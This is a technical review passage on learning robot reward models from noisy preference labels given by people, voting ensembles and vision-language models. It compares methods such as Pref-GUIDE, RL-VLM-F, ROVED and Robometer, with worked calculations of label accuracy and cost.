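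Pref-GUIDE Individual compares scores only over short periods, in which a person's standards should hardly change. It takes ten scores in a row, about 5 seconds' worth, and turns every pair into a preference label. If the two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the range, the label is a tie. A Bradley–Terry reward model then learns from the labels. At two scores a second, ten minutes would give 1,200 scores and nearly 11,000 different pairs, though the pairs contain no more information than the scores.

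Another version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the participants' 50 personal reward models. Each model votes on every pair of clips, a tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the average becomes the label used to train a final reward model. If 30 models vote for clip A, 10 vote for clip B and 10 call a tie, the label for A is 35/50, or 0.70.

With the 15 highest scorers, Individual beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure, so converting scores into preferences did not make up for poor scores. Voting did best in every game with both groups, and in the maze games it beat even the reward written by experts.

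However, voting uses 50 people's time, while Individual and GUIDE use one person's. A fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on everyone's combined data. That model did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two maze games. Ji and Chen think conflicting labels caused the worse maze results. Replacing the average vote with a simple majority decision lowered performance, which suggests the size of a majority is useful information.

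Voting worked about as well with all 50 participants as with the 15 best. Ji and Chen attribute this to voting filtering out the weaker participants' noise. The method has all 50 models vote, however, and if it did so for both groups, a simpler explanation is that both sets of agents learned from much the same votes. In Find Treasure, the 15 highest scorers' models cast 29.85 per cent of the winning votes, and the 15 lowest scorers' models cast 29.77 per cent. If the lowest scorers' models had been much noisier, they should have cast fewer of the winning votes.

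### What a discriminator does with inconsistent answers

The scores in these studies drifted because each clip was scored on its own. Comparisons avoid some of this drift because a person judges both clips by the same standard. The 2020 discriminator loses part of that advantage because it rates each clip separately.

Zhan and colleagues hope that their discriminator can correct a tired person's labels. The discriminator can average out random mistakes if it learns only the general pattern, but if it memorises individual clips, it will repeat the wrong labels.

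The timing of errors also matters, because people get tired late in a session, when the clips show the robot's newest behaviour. If a person answers carefully while the clips show stumbling but is guessing by the time they show running, the discriminator can learn about running only from guesses. Averaging these guesses cannot help, because they contain no information.

A tired person might watch only the end of each clip, like the short-sighted teacher in *B-Pref*. Their answers would be consistent, and the discriminator would learn that a good ending outweighs everything before it. No one could tell from the answers alone whether the person had this habit or really wanted a robot that finishes on its feet. The discriminator would then apply the habit to every new pair, including those the person would have judged properly after a rest.

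Merging several people's answers can hide disagreement among them. Suppose half the raters always prefer a fast gait, half always prefer a careful one, and every pair compares the two. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for both gaits, as it would for a single rater who guessed. If the first group gives three-quarters of the answers, the outputs become 0.75 for the fast gait and 0.25 for the careful one. If the gait with the higher output is then labeled better, the fast gait wins every time and the second group has no influence on the labels.

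Voting, as in Pref-GUIDE, gives each person equal weight no matter how many answers they gave, and an averaged label preserves the size of the disagreement. But voting still produces one reward for everybody. Training a fast robot for some people and a careful one for others would require recording who gave which answer.

How much people disagree depends on what they are asked to judge. *AlignDiff* (2023), which presents a method for adjusting a robot's style of movement, asked three people to judge the same 100 pairs of videos. They agreed well on concrete attributes, for which they had detailed guidelines, and less well on how human the movement looked. These three had to come back for this test because everyone had judged different pairs in the original data collection.

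### Measurements that would tell these cases apart

A study could measure random error by showing some pairs to the same person twice, well apart and with left and right swapped. If a person errs independently with probability e, the two answers agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 82 per cent therefore implies an error rate of 10 per cent. With 100 repeated pairs, the measured agreement would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points, and the repeats would take five to eight minutes at the speed of the 2017 contractors. Swapping the left and right clips in the repeats would also reveal a habit of picking the left one. Comparing early repeats with late ones would show whether fatigue affects the error rate.

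Measuring disagreement between people requires several of them to judge the same pairs. Two people who want the same thing and each make random errors 10 per cent of the time should agree on 82 per cent of pairs, the same rate expected when one such person judges the pairs twice. If each person matches their own earlier answers at that rate but the two agree with each other only 60 per cent of the time, random error cannot account for the difference.

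Repeated judgments cannot reveal a habit that a person follows both times, such as watching only the end. To detect such habits, the study would need the same person, when rested, to judge some of the pairs again with time to replay them, giving more considered answers. The discriminator, trained only on quick answers to other pairs, would then label the pairs on which the quick and considered answers differ. If its labels mostly match the considered answers, it has smoothed out the errors, as Zhan and colleagues hope; if they mostly match the quick ones, it has learned the errors as if they were preferences. The 2020 study's check against the scripted teacher could not distinguish these outcomes.

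The considered answers should cover behaviour from after the handover, which the participants in GUIDE never scored. The same people could also compare the trained robots without knowing which had learned from their labels and which from the discriminator's.

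## Pretrained vision-language models as the stand-in

The 2020 discriminator learned only from a person's answers. A vision-language model has already learned from a huge collection of images and text what an open drawer or a folded cloth looks like. Given a sentence from a person describing the goal, it can compare two pictures of a robot's work without needing that person's answers.

### From a sentence to a reward

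Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built this idea into PEBBLE, the system that SURF also extends. The loop has four steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores images of the scene.
2. The program draws two images at random and sends them to the vision-language model with the goal, such as getting a cube as close as possible to a hole. The model describes both images and compares them.
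3. A second prompt repeats this description and asks for a label: first image better, second better, or no clear difference. The program discards pairs with no clear difference.
4. A reward model trains on the remaining labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the policy trains on its rewards.

A segment here is a single image. The reward model learns from the images, while the simulator gives the policy the positions of the robot and the objects.

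The team tested the method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, three tasks for a robot arm, and three that involved cloth, rope or a glass of water. On all except folding cloth, the robot did at least as well as when it was trained with labels from the true reward. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

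When Wang and colleagues asked the same model to score single images from 0 to 1 instead of comparing images, the robot did worse on every task. In the drawer-opening task, the learned reward stayed at zero, probably because nearly all the scores were zero. Comparisons had also worked better than scores in 2017, when people gave the labels.

For the arm tasks, the team made the robot transparent in the images so that the model would focus on the object. This is easy in a simulator, but a real camera image would need editing. Making the robot transparent also kept the labels from reflecting how the arm moved.

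### How often the labels are right

Wang and colleagues found more right labels than wrong ones on every task, and generally fewer errors when the two images differed more in progress towards the goal. Three later papers give figures. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote each segment as a list of coordinates and had a language model compare the lists. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed a vision-language model the first, middle and last frames of each segment. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used single images and models small enough to run on one graphics card.

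| Study | Model that gave the labels | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, arm tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 65–72% |
| Luu and colleagues, arm tasks | Gemini | 69–81% |
| Müller and Kudenko, arm tasks | Ovis2, 16 billion parameters | 48–59% |
| Müller and Kudenko, kitchen tasks | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 60–75% |

Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The rows are not directly comparable because each study drew its pairs differently. "Right" means agreeing with the simulator's measure of progress, not with a person. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

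Tu and colleagues attribute part of the error rate to the robot's behaviour early in training. In one of their examples, the robot has to press a button, but the arm drifts upwards in one segment and backwards and to the left in the other. Neither segment gets near the button, and a person would also struggle to choose between them. When GPT-4o-mini labelled such pairs without any safeguard, it was right 58 per cent of the time and the robot did not learn the task.

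The first safeguard is to query the model twice, swapping the order of the two segments the second time, and to discard the pair if the answers conflict. This removed 34 to 38 per cent of pairs. A model that always answered at random would give conflicting answers on half of them. The 36.7 per cent removed on the button task is what we would expect if the model answered correctly both times on 27 per cent of pairs and at random on the other 73 per cent. It would then be right on 63 per cent of all pairs and 71 per cent of those that passed the check, close to the measured 63 and 72 per cent. If this explanation is correct, more than half of the labels that passed still came from random answers.

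The order of the images can matter even more. Müller and Kudenko found that Ovis2 preferred the second image at least 80 per cent of the time on the arm tasks. It did so in 93 per cent of comparisons on the drawer task, so asking about each pair in both orders and discarding those with conflicting answers would have removed at least 88 per cent of the pairs.

The second safeguard adds easier comparisons. The language model writes an imaginary segment that starts where the better of the two real segments starts and gets closer to the goal, and the program records it as the winner. The imaginary segment need not be physically possible, because only the reward model trains on it. Success rates were poor without these segments. When they were the only safeguard, the robot learned quickly at first but often became unstable.

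With both safeguards and 2,000 queries per run, the robot performed about as well overall on eight simulated arm tasks as one trained using PEBBLE with a scripted teacher, though it learned more slowly on some. The team tried the larger GPT-4o on one task, and both labels and policies improved. GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much for the same amount of text.

### Asking only about doubtful pairs

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, the closest of these methods to the 2020 proposal. A fairly small model labels most of the pairs, and a more expensive oracle, which can be a person or a large vision-language model, labels the rest. The small model trains further on answers collected as the robot learns.

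The stand-in for the person is an embedding model, which turns a text or an image into a vector. The reward for each frame is the cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1, between the frame's vector and the goal's vector. ROVED adds up these rewards over the 50 frames of each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred, however small the difference.

To find doubtful labels, ROVED compares each one with the reward model's prediction. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which for a plain win is −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the labelled winner. The program then sorts the pairs into three groups:

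- If the divergence is below a lower threshold, the label counts as clean and the reward model trains on it.
- If it is above 6.9, the reward model gave the labelled winner less than one chance in a thousand. The program assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
- If it is in between, the pair counts as uncertain. The oracle labels up to 32 of these pairs every 3,000 steps, until its budget runs out.

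The lower threshold changes during training:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5 · ρ + β · s.

Here ρ is the largest loss on the pairs that the program accepted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β falls from 3 to 1. If ρ and s both stay at 0.5, the threshold falls from 2.44 to 1.44. The program then accepts labels to which the reward model assigns a probability of at least 9 per cent at the start and at least 24 per cent at the end.

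The uncertain pairs are therefore those where the embedding model's label conflicts with the reward model's prediction. A pair to which the reward model gives even odds has a divergence of only 0.69, so its label counts as clean in this example. If both models make the same mistake, the pair never goes to the oracle. Reversing labels does not help much either. The new label differs from the reward model's prediction by less than 0.001, so training on it hardly changes the reward model, whether the label is right or wrong.

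### Fine-tuning the labeller

The oracle's answers train both the reward model and the labeller. Ghosh and colleagues leave the embedding model unchanged and add two small trainable networks, one that adjusts the text vector and one that adjusts the image vectors. These networks train on the first 250 oracle labels, then on the oracle's answers for uncertain pairs. The training uses the usual preference loss, with the similarities between the adjusted vectors as rewards.

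A second objective needs no labels. Another small network takes the adjusted vectors of two consecutive images and predicts the action the robot took between them. It could not predict that the gripper moved left if the vectors didn't include the gripper's position. This training therefore keeps information about movement in the vectors that the original model, trained on general images, might leave out.

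This addresses the 2020 method's problem with stale labels. When the team removed the action-prediction objective, the success rate rose and then fell. They attribute this to the oracle labels, which came from an earlier, worse policy and did not prepare the labeller for better behaviour. The success rate also rose and then fell when they did not fine-tune the labeller at all, whereas the full method stayed stable.

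### The savings, and who the oracle was

The team tested eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. To decide how many labels to allow, they first found how many PEBBLE needed to succeed more than half the time. On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. It needed 63.5 per cent fewer for pressing a button, 66.6 per cent fewer for sweeping and 80 per cent fewer for opening a drawer. ROVED also beat SURF with the same number of oracle labels.

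Some of this advantage comes from the vision-language model's labels rather than from how pairs are chosen for the oracle. When the oracle labelled randomly chosen pairs instead, performance fell below the full method's but could still exceed PEBBLE's with the same number of oracle labels.

The larger figure, 90 per cent, comes from reusing a fine-tuned labeller. A labeller fine-tuned on opening a door was reused to train a robot to open a drawer, and one fine-tuned on closing a window was reused for opening one. The saving was at least 75 per cent, and in the best case 2,500 oracle labels matched PEBBLE with 25,000. Ghosh and colleagues call these savings cumulative, but the figures seem to cover only the labels for the second task. Suppose PEBBLE would need 25,000 labels for each of two tasks, and ROVED saves half on the first and 90 per cent on the second. ROVED then uses 15,000 labels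 instead of 50,000, a saving of 70 per cent over both tasks.

The paper describes no human participants and does not say who or what supplied the oracle labels in the main experiments. They probably came from a scripted teacher, since a person working at the speed of the 2017 contractors would need 21 to 35 hours to provide the 25,000 labels for a single run. In another test the oracle was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 of Gemini's labels as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000.

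The savings are therefore in the number of queries, and how much human time this saves is untested. A scripted teacher can label any uncertain pair correctly, while a person may find some pairs as hard as the models do. Ghosh and colleagues also do not report how often the labeller was right before or after fine-tuning. They show only that, after fine-tuning, its rewards followed the progress of five expert recordings more closely.

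### Learning in spite of wrong labels

ROVED tries to correct wrong labels. The other two methods limit the harm that wrong labels do.

Luu and colleagues leave out the reward model, so its errors can't add to those in the labels. They train the policy on recorded behaviour with contrastive preference learning, which gives each segment a score based on the policy's own probabilities:

S = α · sum of γ^t · ln π(a|s).

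This score replaces the total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1, and each segment has ten actions. If the policy gives every action in segment A a probability of 0.5 and every action in segment B a probability of 0.25, the scores are −0.69 and −1.39, and the predicted chance that A wins is two in three. If A is the labeled winner, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's. The full method also includes a constant that changes the weight of the losing segment.

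The team handled noise by discarding ties, which made up 3 to 36 per cent of the labels, and by randomly switching off part of the network during training to keep it from memorising individual labels. The best proportion to switch off differed between tasks. The team chose it by success rate, which someone with a new task might not be able to measure.

The table gives average success rates on four simulated arm tasks. About half of the recorded attempts had succeeded.

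| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Copying the recordings | 52% |
| Gemini's labels, with a reward model | 62% |
| Gemini's labels, without a reward model | 70% |
| True labels, without a reward model | 78% |

Wrong labels lowered performance by about 8 percentage points, and using a reward model lowered it by about 8 more. Tuning may explain part of the second drop, since Luu and colleagues suggest that the reward model needed more of it for recorded data.

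Müller and Kudenko keep the learned preference model but restrict what it can reward. They assume that the robot already receives a true reward of 1 for each step in which the task is complete. The preference model supplies a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how close each state is to the goal, and the robot receives an additional reward of

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Without discounting, moving from a potential of 0.2 to one of 0.5 earns 0.3, and moving back costs 0.3. Approaching the goal and retreating over and over therefore earns nothing, which closes the loophole that a player could exploit in the Atari experiments. A long-established theorem guarantees that this kind of bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, however wrong the potential is.

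To test this, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program whose labels were right a fixed percentage of the time. In a door-opening task, 60 per cent accuracy was enough to speed up learning, and the robot still learned the task when every label was wrong. By contrast, adding RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks.

This protection requires a true signal of success. It also prevents the labels from changing which behaviour is best. They can help a robot find the drawer sooner, but they can't train it to open the drawer gently if the true reward doesn't depend on gentleness.

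### Tests on physical robots

Wang and colleagues, Tu and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues, and Müller and Kudenko all ran their experiments in simulation. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies RL-VLM-F-style labels to learning from recorded data.

Luu and colleagues tested their method on a real Sawyer arm, which had to pick up a banana and open a drawer. They recorded 100 remote-controlled attempts, about 60 per cent of them successful, and collected 1,000 labels from Gemini. Their method had the highest success rate on both tasks, and RL-VLM-F also produced working policies. But each method had only ten trials per task, and a robot that succeeds 70 per cent of the time can easily score from five to nine out of ten. A reward based on CLIP, the older image-and-text model, failed completely. For the drawer, the paper lists CLIP's goal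 text as "the door of the safe is opened", so the comparison with CLIP on that task may have been unfair.

The strongest results on physical robots come from a model that replaces both the person and the reward model. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on a million recordings, mostly of 21 kinds of robots. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates progress at each frame and whether the task is complete. It also predicts which of two videos better follows the instruction.

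No one labelled these comparisons by hand. The program made them in three ways:

- It paired a successful attempt with a failed or less complete one at the same task, and marked the better attempt as preferred.
- It paired recordings of two different tasks, and marked the one that matched the instruction as preferred.
- It reversed part of a successful recording, so that the robot seemed to undo its work, and marked the original as preferred.

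Adding comparisons to the training improved the rewards, even though the robot learns from the progress estimates. The team measured how well the final reward ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The coefficient was 0.31 for a model trained on progress alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons also included failed attempts. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that about 82 per cent of pairs were in the right order.

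On a real arm, a pretrained policy that succeeded 20 per cent of the time reached 85 per cent after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards. With RoboReward, an earlier general reward model, it reached 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. A person only had to reset the scene. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the rise from 20 to 85 per cent is too large to be chance.

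### Compared with a small discriminator

A pretrained model needs far fewer human labels before it can be used. RL-VLM-F and the methods that followed it can work without any, while a discriminator trained from scratch is useless until someone has provided enough labels. But none of these papers trains a small discriminator on a person's labels and compares it with a pretrained model on the same task.

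The nearest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who trained a network with 500 million parameters, without the pretrained vision-language model, on the same million recordings as Robometer. Its Kendall coefficient was 0.01, against 0.64 for Robometer. However, the network was also smaller than Robometer and had a different design, and it had to judge unfamiliar scenes, whereas the 2020 discriminator only had to judge one simulated robot. Pretraining on general images and text was not enough by itself. When the team fine-tuned the original vision-language model on 11,000 recordings of successes and failures, it reached only 0.10, while Robometer reached 0.80 after the same fine-tuning.

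The discriminator's main advantage should be that it can learn a particular person's preferences from their answers, including ones they never put into words, such as a dislike of a hopper that drags its foot. A pretrained model can use only the goal sentence and what it has learned about such tasks in general. ROVED could in principle learn personal preferences through fine-tuning, but its experiments measured only task success. Robometer's comparisons mostly set success against failure or one task against another, so they provide little evidence about which of two successful movements a person would prefer. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give two people with different tastes the same goal sentence.

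Most of these models have trouble judging fine differences in motion because of what they receive as input. A single image cannot show whether an arm is approaching a drawer or leaving it, and three frames can miss a foot that drags between them. ROVED's labeller uses every frame but adds up a separate similarity for each, so a recording of a drawer opening gets the same total when played backwards. Robometer takes frame order into account, but Liang and colleagues warn that it cannot detect contact forces or an unstable grip until the effects become visible. The 2020 discriminator receives states and actions, which contain much more detail about movement, but it is unknown whether it can learn to use that detail from a few hundred answers.

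Once trained, the discriminator needs the least computation per label, almost none, because the network is so small. ROVED's embedding model comes close, at less than 0.009 seconds per label. Ghosh and colleagues report about 5 seconds for a large vision-language model, which makes the embedding model roughly 550 times as fast, although they write that it is more than 1,000 times as fast. Luu and colleagues needed about ten hours for 10,000 labels, or 3.6 seconds each. That is about as fast as the 2017 contractors, so a large model saves the person's time but doesn't produce labels any faster unless it handles many queries at once. None of these papers gives a price per label to compare with the contractors' wage, which came to about 0.7 cents per label.
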